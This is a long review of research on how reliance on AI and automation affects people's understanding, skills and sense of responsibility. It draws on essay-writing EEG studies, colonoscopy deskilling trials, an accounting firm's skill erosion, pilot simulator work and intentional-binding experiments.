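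*Your Brain on ChatGPT* gives little reliable information about the quality of the essays. A summary in the paper describes one set of ChatGPT essays as mostly copied and pasted with minimal editing. Essays by people who used ChatGPT only in the last session scored mostly above average. Stanković and colleagues call for a more systematic comparison of quality, with both teachers and AI marking the essays.

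News reports paid most attention to the EEG results. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that connections between brain areas were strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in ChatGPT users. They counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, but Stanković and colleagues explain that a group with fewer of these connections does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how they had allowed for chance findings, and in some frequency bands the ChatGPT group had stronger connections than one of the other groups. Even a sound finding of weaker connectivity could mean that people paid attention differently, changed strategy or were less motivated, and it would not show whether they could explain their essays.

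The claim that the harm builds up depends on the weakest part of the study, the fourth session, where people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone did not fully return to normal. Only 18 people took part, across two groups, and they wrote on topics they had already covered. No group kept its old method on a familiar topic, so practice could have affected the results. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the two groups quoted more accurately.

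Stanković and colleagues estimate that the study would have needed about 159 participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Most psychologists set a less strict standard, but a study with 54 participants, and later 18, could still easily miss real differences or exaggerate those it finds. Kosmyna's team has been more cautious than many headlines. In its *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, the team asks journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" or "damage", and says it released the paper when peer review had only just begun.

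### When the AI gives a wrong answer

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research comparing systems that gave direct answers with systems that supported people's deliberation. At a loan desk, a direct answer might be "refuse", while support for deliberation might be a note that debt repayments exceed a third of income and a question about whether the applicant has other earnings. People came to rely more on the direct answers over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors.

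Spatola's article covers a case missing from the dispute over nuclear control rooms, in which a reliable system later gives wrong advice. But the article is a comment on US government policy, and it doesn't state the number of participants, describe the tasks or report the size of the effect. It supports the idea that early success can make people less watchful, but an organisation could not use it to estimate how much less watchful they become.

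In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report a larger set of experiments on what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and careful reasoning. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

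Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether it was right. According to the newsletter *The AI Mind Trick*, they consulted it on more than half of the questions. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points over the baseline when the assistant was right and fell by about 15 points when it was wrong.

These figures help to explain why an organisation might see only a benefit. If the assistant is right in a share *r* of cases, the average change in accuracy is:

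25 × *r* − 15 × (1 − *r*) percentage points

With an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy rises by 21 points. Accuracy would fall only if the assistant were right less than 37.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are based on the assumption that people consult and trust a good assistant as much as a bad one. They would probably trust the good one more, which would increase both the gain when it is right and the loss when it is wrong.

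The fall below the baseline means that the AI led some people to answer incorrectly a puzzle they could have solved. This is closer to automation bias than to a loss of understanding, and cognitive surrender may be partly a new name for that bias. Deferring to the AI can also be a sensible way to save effort, as in Dell'Acqua's model. The experiments show how readily people defer to an AI, but not what they understand afterwards.

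### Why people may not notice the loss

Even without AI, people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as a zip or a flush toilet. Participants rated themselves lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was stronger for the workings of devices than for facts, such as the capitals of countries, or procedures, such as baking biscuits. People generally know whether they can name a capital, but often don't discover the gaps in an explanation until they try to give one.

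Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people confuse what they can work out while looking at an object with what they remember. AI could plausibly strengthen this confusion, because people can ask it for an explanation at any time, but their experiments predate chatbots and did not test this. Sankaranarayanan's explanation window worked much like their procedure. One participant, who had been about to accept the AI's code and move on, said the window "made me realize I didn't actually know why the state was updating".

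Most direct evidence of overconfidence among AI users is not about their understanding. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced developers working on familiar software were about 19 per cent slower with AI but believed they were about 20 per cent faster. Wheeler treats this as a sign of the false confidence that critics of AI-written code predict. But people can misjudge their speed and still judge accurately how well they understand their code. The slowdown may also be out of date. METR's later study could not produce a reliable estimate, mainly because many developers were unwilling to work without AI, but METR thinks the tools probably sped developers up in early 2026.

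People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to which AI advice helps them. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared eight styles of AI advice in a fact-checking task and found that the styles people preferred consistently differed from those that helped them most. An organisation that chose an assistant by asking its reviewers which one they liked could therefore pick one that made them less accurate.

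But there is also evidence that people notice when they have learned less. Shen and Tamkin's AI users rated their own learning lower than the group without AI did, and some said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Kosmyna's ChatGPT users also recognised that their essays were less their own. People may sense that they have learned less without knowing how much less, or may notice only when someone asks. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by having AI users predict their scores before an unaided test.

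### When AI help improves understanding

In at least one sizeable experiment, however, access to AI improved people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by Contractor and Reyes, who gave some of 211 participants access to an AI assistant and later tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had been given access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

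*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, that found the opposite. People performed better while they had help from AI, but their later performance without help fell by about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

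A third result, from Fan and colleagues' study of 117 people, lies between these two. ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or how well they could apply it elsewhere. A study of that size could miss a modest effect in either direction. Recordings of how participants worked also showed that those with ChatGPT monitored their own work less.

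Failing to gain an ability is different from losing one. Shen and Tamkin mention a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not once the AI was taken away. They were no worse off than before, since they had never been able to do the work alone. But if a bank made them responsible for checking the AI's analyses, they wouldn't be able to do it. Testing people before and after AI is introduced would show whether their ability had declined, and comparing their ability with what the job requires would show whether they knew enough.

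The way people use AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. In the studies by Contractor and Reyes, Liu and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, people who asked for explanations or hints later did better than people who asked for finished work. All three studies assigned access to AI at random but let participants choose how to use it, so the difference may arise because better learners ask better questions. Sankaranarayanan's experiment has flaws, but it randomly assigned who had to explain the code, and its result supports the idea that how people use AI makes a difference in itself.

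The amount of help AI gives can also affect understanding. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues on taking notes with AI. Highly automated note-taking saved effort at the time but reduced what people understood and remembered later, whereas an intermediate amount of help could keep them more engaged. The paper also cites an experiment by Friedman and colleagues that varied the length of AI explanations. When the AI's reasoning was wrong, people found the errors more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones.

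Working conditions probably influence what help people ask for. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, and a few responded by having the assistant write everything. A loan officer with 200 files and a turnaround target has the same reason to ask for a finished letter. If she had time to question the AI about unusual cases, the same software might teach her something about lending.

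### What short studies miss

Most of these people used AI for a few hours at most and took their test on the same day. Contractor and Reyes followed people for a week. Kosmyna's study lasted four months but included only three or four essay sessions. A gap in scores on a test taken minutes after a task may close if people return to the material, or if those who learned more at first also forget more. It may widen if people skip the basics and then have nothing to build on. None of these studies followed experienced staff at work for the months or years it would take to see whether they lost skills they already had.

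The artificial setting could bias the results in either direction. Anthropic notes that Shen and Tamkin's participants knew a quiz was coming, so they may have paid more attention to the AI's code than they would at work. On the other hand, programmers who must maintain a program for years have more reason to understand it than participants paid for one session. A reviewer who sees thousands of similar loan files might also pick up patterns that no one could learn from two tasks.

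Both programming experiments used AI models released in 2024 that answered questions in a chat panel. Newer systems can plan a program, write it and correct their own errors with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from such systems, because they no longer have to work out what to ask. This prediction is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it. People using a more capable system might also have fewer faults to repair by hand, so an organisation would need to know how much understanding its staff lose and how often they still need it.

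## Does ability fade with long use at work?

A workplace could lose abilities through long use of automated systems in several ways. An experienced loan officer could get worse at assessing files for lack of practice, because a program now does it. A trainee who has always had the program could fail to learn the job. And the last officer who can decide a case by hand could retire, leaving the office dependent on the program even though no individual's skills have declined.

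Each of these losses needs a different test. To show that experts are getting out of practice, researchers have to measure the same people's unaided work before and after the software arrives. To show that newcomers aren't learning, they have to compare people who trained with and without it. Individual scores don't capture the loss of the last expert, so researchers have to count who can still do the work. Researchers have measured experts' decline and newcomers' learning, mostly in medicine, but the danger of losing the last expert is still largely inferred.

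### Experienced doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Software can now mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. Across 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

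*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares what the same doctors found in unaided colonoscopies before and after they began working with AI software. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial and switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors continued to do some examinations unaided. The study compared these with unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after that, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average.

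Between 8 September 2021 and 9 March 2022, the unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations on days when the software was on. This was about 3 points higher than their unaided rate after the software was installed, but about 3 points lower than their unaided rate before. A hospital that began measuring only after installation would have seen only the improvement. Either difference could be due to chance, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors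 whose unaided performance had already declined.

The centres also became busier after the software was introduced. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 afterwards, over periods of similar length. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection both with and without the software was lower than the unaided rate before its introduction. Doctors' skills may have declined, with the software making up part of the loss, but a heavier workload could also have lowered detection overall.

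The patients had changed too. More of them were men, which would normally raise the detection rate, but their median age had dropped from 62 to 59, which would lower it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before. However, the adjustment only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, so it could not correct for age differences within those groups.

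The fall was also very uneven. The rates after introduction in this table come from subtracting each centre's earlier figures from its totals.

| Centre | Unaided detection before | Unaided detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

The two centres that started highest fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without Centre 3, the rate still drops from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, although a drop of that size in the remaining examinations could be chance.

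Even if the software did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise adenomas. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, the problem is partly one of effort, and it might disappear as soon as doctors knew the software was gone for good.

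Doctors may instead have moved their attention elsewhere. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing more of the bowel lining. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried, citing an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. They take this to mean that the doctors were waiting for it to mark a polyp. The Polish team replied that its work was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

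### Studies that found no decline

The best comparison so far comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal.

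With only six doctors, a small loss is still possible. The results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase in the odds of finding a polyp. That range excludes the 31 per cent reduction Budzyń and colleagues estimated. Three doctors did worse after using AI and three did better, as one might expect if AI had no lasting effect.

The experienced doctors also didn't find more polyps with the software on than with it off. They may have paid little attention to it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some disliked it. People who don't rely on a program are unlikely to lose the skill it replaces, so the result is less reassuring for workplaces where staff rely heavily on software.

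The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about the same before and after, at roughly 6 per 100 examinations. Perhaps AI makes doctors less likely to notice small polyps without affecting how often they find the more dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas were so rare in the Polish study that it could easily have missed a change.

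Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that deskilling might fade after doctors stop using AI. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a hospital in Yokohama that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and where doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. Among 4,712 patients matched for comparison, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before AI arrived kept up a higher detection rate when working without it, and the others showed no significant change.

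Over three years, doctors could improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of ability. The patients examined with and without AI also may not have been fully comparable. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of those examined without AI and 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Yokohama team attributes this gap mainly to differences between the patients that the matching missed. The team also says that studies of deskilling have differed too much in methods, participants and length to allow a firm conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

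### An accounting firm without its software

The endoscopists kept doing colonoscopies, but Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm where software had taken over much more of a task. For years its accountants had relied on a program that handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose cost has to be spread over the years in which a company uses them. When the firm switched to a less automated program, they were unable to do the work that the old one had done for them. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the change came during a major reorganisation and caused serious problems for clients.

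In the researchers' model, staff and managers rely more on a program because it saves time and usually works. This makes them complacent, so they assume all is well without knowing whether it is. They become less aware of what is going on in the task, do less to stay competent at it, and assess the results less, so their skill declines. They then find it harder to check the program or work without it, and rely on it even more. One accountant told the researchers that with an automated task "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

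Staff and managers may not notice the decline while the program works. Suppose a client buys a machine for €50,000 and expects to use it for five years, but the program spreads the cost over ten. The accounts will show a cost of €5,000 a year instead of €10,000, but the columns will still add up and the report will arrive on time. An accountant who understands the calculation might question the figure, while one who only checks that the report is complete would probably approve it.

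Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues describe the program as "seemingly effective" in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an earlier paper apparently about the same case. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the loss latent because it became noticeable only when the company withdrew the software.

The case is strong evidence that such a loss can happen, but not that it usually does. The researchers studied one company and built their model to explain what they found there. They checked the model with professional accountants, whose agreement makes it more plausible but doesn't test its predictions. The case also can't show how much of the problem came from lost practice, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "skill erosion" for both losing knowledge and failing to develop it. An accountant who joined after the company began using the program might never have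 known how to do the task by hand.

Popular accounts make the loss sound larger than the paper does. Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating impact* describes employees who could no longer perform "core accounting tasks", whereas the paper refers to one specific accounting process. The researchers don't regard every lost skill as a problem. Few drivers of automatic cars, for example, need to change gear by hand. The accountants' loss mattered more because they were still responsible for work they no longer understood well enough.

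### Which of a pilot's skills last

The accountants had lost the ability to reason through a task, and research on pilots suggests that this ability may fade more easily than physical skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots mostly still scanned their instruments and handled the aircraft well, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed.

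Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they stay engaged in supervising the automation. If so, reviewers might keep theirs too, since a person can follow what a program is doing without taking over the work. But the causation could run the other way, because pilots who navigate easily may also find it easier to stay interested. The researchers also had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so some of the weaknesses may have been there all along.

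Bainbridge expected physical skill to decline without use, but the simulator results suggest that it lasts better than she feared. The question isn't settled, since the Polish endoscopy team's reply to the letters cites other aviation research as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Pilots' thinking skills are more relevant to a loan desk than their manual skills.

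### Six months with a chatbot

Long-term evidence on people who use generative AI is much weaker. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI every day rose from 52 to 96 per cent. Most of the data were participants' own reports of their AI use and confidence, but each survey also included four mathematical problems.

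In the results that Hümmer and colleagues highlight, accuracy was 95 per cent on the simplest problem and 48 per cent on the most complex, which is a difference between easy and hard problems, not a decline over time. Participants could use ChatGPT, so the problems didn't test their unaided ability. Some people dropped out between surveys and others joined, and there was no comparison group without AI. The study documents a rapid change in habits and overconfidence on hard problems, but it can't show whether anyone's ability faded. Hümmer and colleagues say six months is too short to establish what happens to skills in the long run.

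### Learning the job with AI

Experts have already developed their skills, but Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainee endoscopists who learn with AI may never learn to search the way the best doctors do. The one-session experiments on programmers support this concern, since people who had AI write all their code learned little from it.

But the most direct evidence on trainee endoscopists suggests that AI can help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six new doctors in Poland. Three had trained with AI and three without, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study compared the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor did without AI after training. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also found sessile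 lesions, a kind of polyp that is easy to miss, in 12.5 per cent of patients, compared with 7.1 per cent.

These figures are less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because only three doctors trained with AI. The researchers used existing records and did not assign trainees to AI at random, so those three may have been more talented or had better teachers. Even if all three had outscored the three who trained without AI, a random split of the six doctors would produce that result one time in 20. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI improves training, but it gives some reason to doubt that AI always harms it.

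Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. These doctors found larger polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after its removal. Adjusting for differences between patients almost eliminated the gap between the first and last figures. The AI helped while it was on, but the doctors apparently learned little from it. Their unaided examinations before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors might be expected to improve in that time anyway. Without a group that never had AI, the trial can't show whether AI slowed their learning.

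These trainees may have done better than the programmers because of the kind of help they received. Polyp-detection software marks a spot on the screen the trainee is already examining, and the trainee must still move the camera, look at the spot and decide what it is. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts taught trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did take about a minute longer over each inspection, although 38 per cent of the timings were missing. A program that drafts a complete refusal letter gives a trainee loan officer much less to do. A program that highlighted an unusual payment in the file and left her to work out its importance would be more like the polyp-detection software.

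### Losing the last person who knows

A team can lose an ability when the people who have it leave, even if no member gets worse at it. Tests of the remaining experts would show no decline. In an invented example, three officers on a loan desk can still decide cases by hand, and nobody else learns how. If each has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all three will have left is 17 per cent after five years and 52 per cent after ten. If only one officer knew how, the chance of losing the ability within five years would be 56 per cent.

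Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, try to put a number on this sort of risk. They work at a research laboratory of the bank Santander and propose a scoring system for deciding which jobs to automate. One part of it covers tacit knowledge, the judgement people gain from experience and can't fully write down:

risk of losing tacit knowledge = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

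Each item runs from 0 to 1. Codifiability is how fully people can write the knowledge down, irreversibility is how hard it would be to recover, and criticality is how much harm mistakes would do. If the score reaches 0.70, the organisation should have people keep doing the job. One senior job given as an example scores 0.56, which is below the threshold. Its score is assumed to rise by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, which would bring it to 0.71 after five years.

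The formula makes people's assumptions explicit, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge an organisation has lost. The laboratory's staff chose the weights by agreement, and the jobs in the examples are stylised. Nobody tested whether jobs with high scores lost more knowledge after automation.

The accounting firm case is the closest to direct evidence, because the whole firm could no longer carry out the process. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute this mainly to staff relying on automation and becoming complacent. The case doesn't show how often firms lose an ability because the last person who had it leaves.

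## When do people stop feeling that a decision is theirs?

A loan officer can keep every skill she needs to assess an application and still regard the refusals she signs as the computer's decisions. Her accuracy doesn't show whether she feels this way, so psychologists ask people how much control they felt, or infer it from their estimates of the time between an action and its result.

### A clock, a key and a tone

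Asking people how much control they felt is simple, but their answers can mislead. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) explains that people who notice that an experiment has several versions of a task tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt equally in control throughout. Measuring intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived time between an act and its effect, is less open to this bias because participants only judge when things happened.

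In the original procedure, the participant watches a clock hand that goes round about every two and a half seconds and reports where it was at a certain moment. She does this in four situations:

1. She presses a key when she likes, nothing follows, and she reports the time of the press.
2. She hears a tone she did not cause and reports the time of the tone.
3. She presses the key, a tone follows 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of the press.
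4. She does the same again but reports the time of the tone.

The first two situations show how far off her reports usually are. Suppose that when her press causes the tone, she places the press 15 milliseconds later than in those situations and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier. The gap has shrunk by 60 milliseconds, so 250 milliseconds seems like 190 to her. Researchers take a larger shrinkage as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Some use a quicker method and ask people to estimate the gap directly. Both methods give noisy estimates, so researchers have to average many trials and can't tell how someone felt about one particular decision.

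Researchers also dispute whether binding measures agency at all. The main argument in its favour was that the shrinkage disappeared when a person's movement was involuntary. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) objects that those experiments used flawed methods, and that later ones found about as much binding without any intended action. When intention did make a difference, the difference was small. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) argues that binding occurs whenever cause and effect are linked, which suggests that people are responding to causation. An officer who clicks "approve" knows that her click sends the letter, but she may not feel that she decided anything. Wen and colleagues report that binding agrees with people's own ratings in some studies and not in others, so it is more convincing when the two agree.

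### Pressing the button after the computer has chosen

People stopped feeling that a decision was theirs in the first experiment to apply the method to automation. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory who had no particular skill at flying. The participants watched a simulated aircraft follow its route, which had to change heading when another aircraft got in the way. Software always detected the conflict, but how much of the remaining work it did varied.

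| Level of automation | Who chose the heading | Who set it | Who pressed the final button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| 2 | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds after the button press, showing whether the change had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated how long this wait lasted. At the fourth level they had no button to press, so the wait began with a light and a sound that marked the computer's action. After nine trials at each level, participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

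With each increase in automation, participants judged the wait to be longer and rated themselves as less of a cause. The third level is the closest to a loan desk where the program recommends and the officer approves. At this level, nothing happened until the participant pressed the button, but participants felt less like the cause than when they had set the heading themselves. The difference was larger when compared with the level where they had also chosen the heading.

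The dispute about binding affects how to read this result. At the first three levels, pressing the button was equally necessary to resolve the conflict, so its actual causal role did not change. But participants may have seen the computer's choice as the more important cause, and the rating scale also asked them about causing the manoeuvre. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people felt less like the cause more strongly than the claim that they felt less in control.

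Thirteen people and nine trials per level are also very few for such a noisy measure. Everyone experienced all four levels, so ratings may have fallen partly because people noticed the differences and answered accordingly. When the actual wait was only 0.75 seconds, the level of automation made no significant difference to how long people judged it to be. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding works only within a range of delays that depends on the task. A loan refusal may take weeks to have its effect, so a bank could not use this method to measure its officers' sense of agency over refusals.

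### Taking credit for the computer's work

More automation doesn't always weaken the feeling of control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. In many trials a computer secretly moved the cursor closer to the centre:

error on the screen = participant's own error × (1 − level of assistance)

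With 90 per cent assistance, someone who steered 100 pixels off target would see the cursor only 10 pixels off. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had done. The results come from two experiments with 30 people each.

| Hidden assistance | Felt control, compared with steering alone | Rating of own performance, compared with steering alone |
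|---|---|---|
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% to 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% and 100% | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues say that automation boosts people's sense of agency until it exceeds 90 per cent, but in their data only one level of assistance, 33 per cent, produced a clear increase over steering alone. People reported about as much control when the computer removed nine-tenths of their error as when they did all the steering themselves. Recordings from one participant suggest that the person's own steering strayed further from the target as assistance increased, which would not have been visible on the screen. When the computer instead enlarged people's errors by two-thirds, they felt less in control.

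The two experiments probably had different results because the automation took over different parts of the task. In the aircraft task, the computer made the choice and the participant only carried it out or approved it. In the tracking task, people steered the whole time, and the cursor went roughly where they wanted. One theory of agency holds that people compare an outcome with what they expected and attribute it to themselves if the two are close. At assistance levels up to 90 per cent, the mismatch may have been too small or too vague to notice.

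Participants in the aircraft task could also see which decisions the computer was making, while nobody told those in the tracking task that they were getting help. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. In an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, cited by Ueda and colleagues, assistance increased felt control even among people who knew about it.

In Nakashima and Kumada (2022), *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, 24 people pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. They knew that the computer would often stop it whatever they did, and in 90 of every 105 trials it did. In those trials they still rated their control over the stop at nearly 6 out of 10, compared with almost 7 when they really had stopped the circle. They couldn't be certain which trials were which, so their ratings were partly reasonable guesses. But when the circle flashed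 as they pressed the key, their average rating rose from 5.82 to 6.08, although the flash didn't affect the stop. Flashes at random moments lowered the rating. The effect is small, but it suggests that if a bank added a confirmation button with no function to its software, its officers might feel slightly more in control.

An organisation should therefore be careful with what reviewers say about their control when the system is doing well, because good results can inflate the feeling of control. Bad results can reduce it, and *It's Not My Fault* (2012) found weaker binding when an action lost money. A bank that asked its officers about control after a quiet month and again after a run of complaints could get different answers even if their work had been exactly the same.

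### Signing a text that a machine wrote

An officer who signs an AI-written refusal letter declares herself its author, whether or not she feels that she wrote it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compared people's sense of authorship with the authorship they declared. Thirty people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of one written by GPT-3 (an early language model), chose one from three that GPT-3 had written, and accepted another GPT-3 card unchanged. They then posted the cards on a website, which had a blank field for the author's name.

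Participants rated who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI", and mostly placed the three AI-written cards nearer to the AI. Yet for each of these cards, only six or seven of the 30 people named the AI as an author. The rest mostly put their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect. Seventeen participants thought people should not have to disclose AI help. One argued that people "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered" to write.

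Participants felt more in control when they could change 30 words than when they chose a card or accepted one, but their sense that the text was theirs did not increase significantly. The cards were 100 to 200 words long, so this was a fairly light edit. Draxler and colleagues mention a study in which people who remixed videos often felt they had to make substantial changes before they could see the result as their own. They also cite an experiment in which people felt more like the author of texts they had written alone than of texts written with AI suggestions. The ChatGPT users in Kosmyna and colleagues' essay study also reported less ownership. These results suggest that letting an officer adjust a few phrases in a finished letter would do little to make it feel like hers.

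People treat human ghostwriters similarly. In Draxler and colleagues' second study, 96 people each received two cards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a human called Sasha. They were more inclined to feel that Sasha owned Sasha's text than that the AI owned the AI's. The gap between who they felt owned the text and whose name they put on the card was also larger for Sasha.

Unlike a decision about someone's money, the postcard task also had no consequences. Asking whom a text should belong to is more about property than responsibility. Managers sign and defend letters that their assistants drafted. An officer could likewise feel that the software wrote the letter but that the refusal was hers, provided she had reached it herself.

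### Responsibility when a computer advises

Researchers have studied decisions with more serious consequences mainly by asking people to imagine them or act them out. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one. The AI's input influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases, and they said they felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

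The implicit measure of agency went up in morally difficult cases. This is compatible with the drop in stated responsibility, which concerns the presence of AI and not the kind of case. Cadets may also be an unusual group, as *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) found signs that junior cadets have a weaker sense of agency than civilians even when they choose freely.

Human advice also influences people. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 US cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. About half of the cadets in each group changed a moral choice after hearing the advice. Following a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that someone has handed a decision over to a machine in particular.

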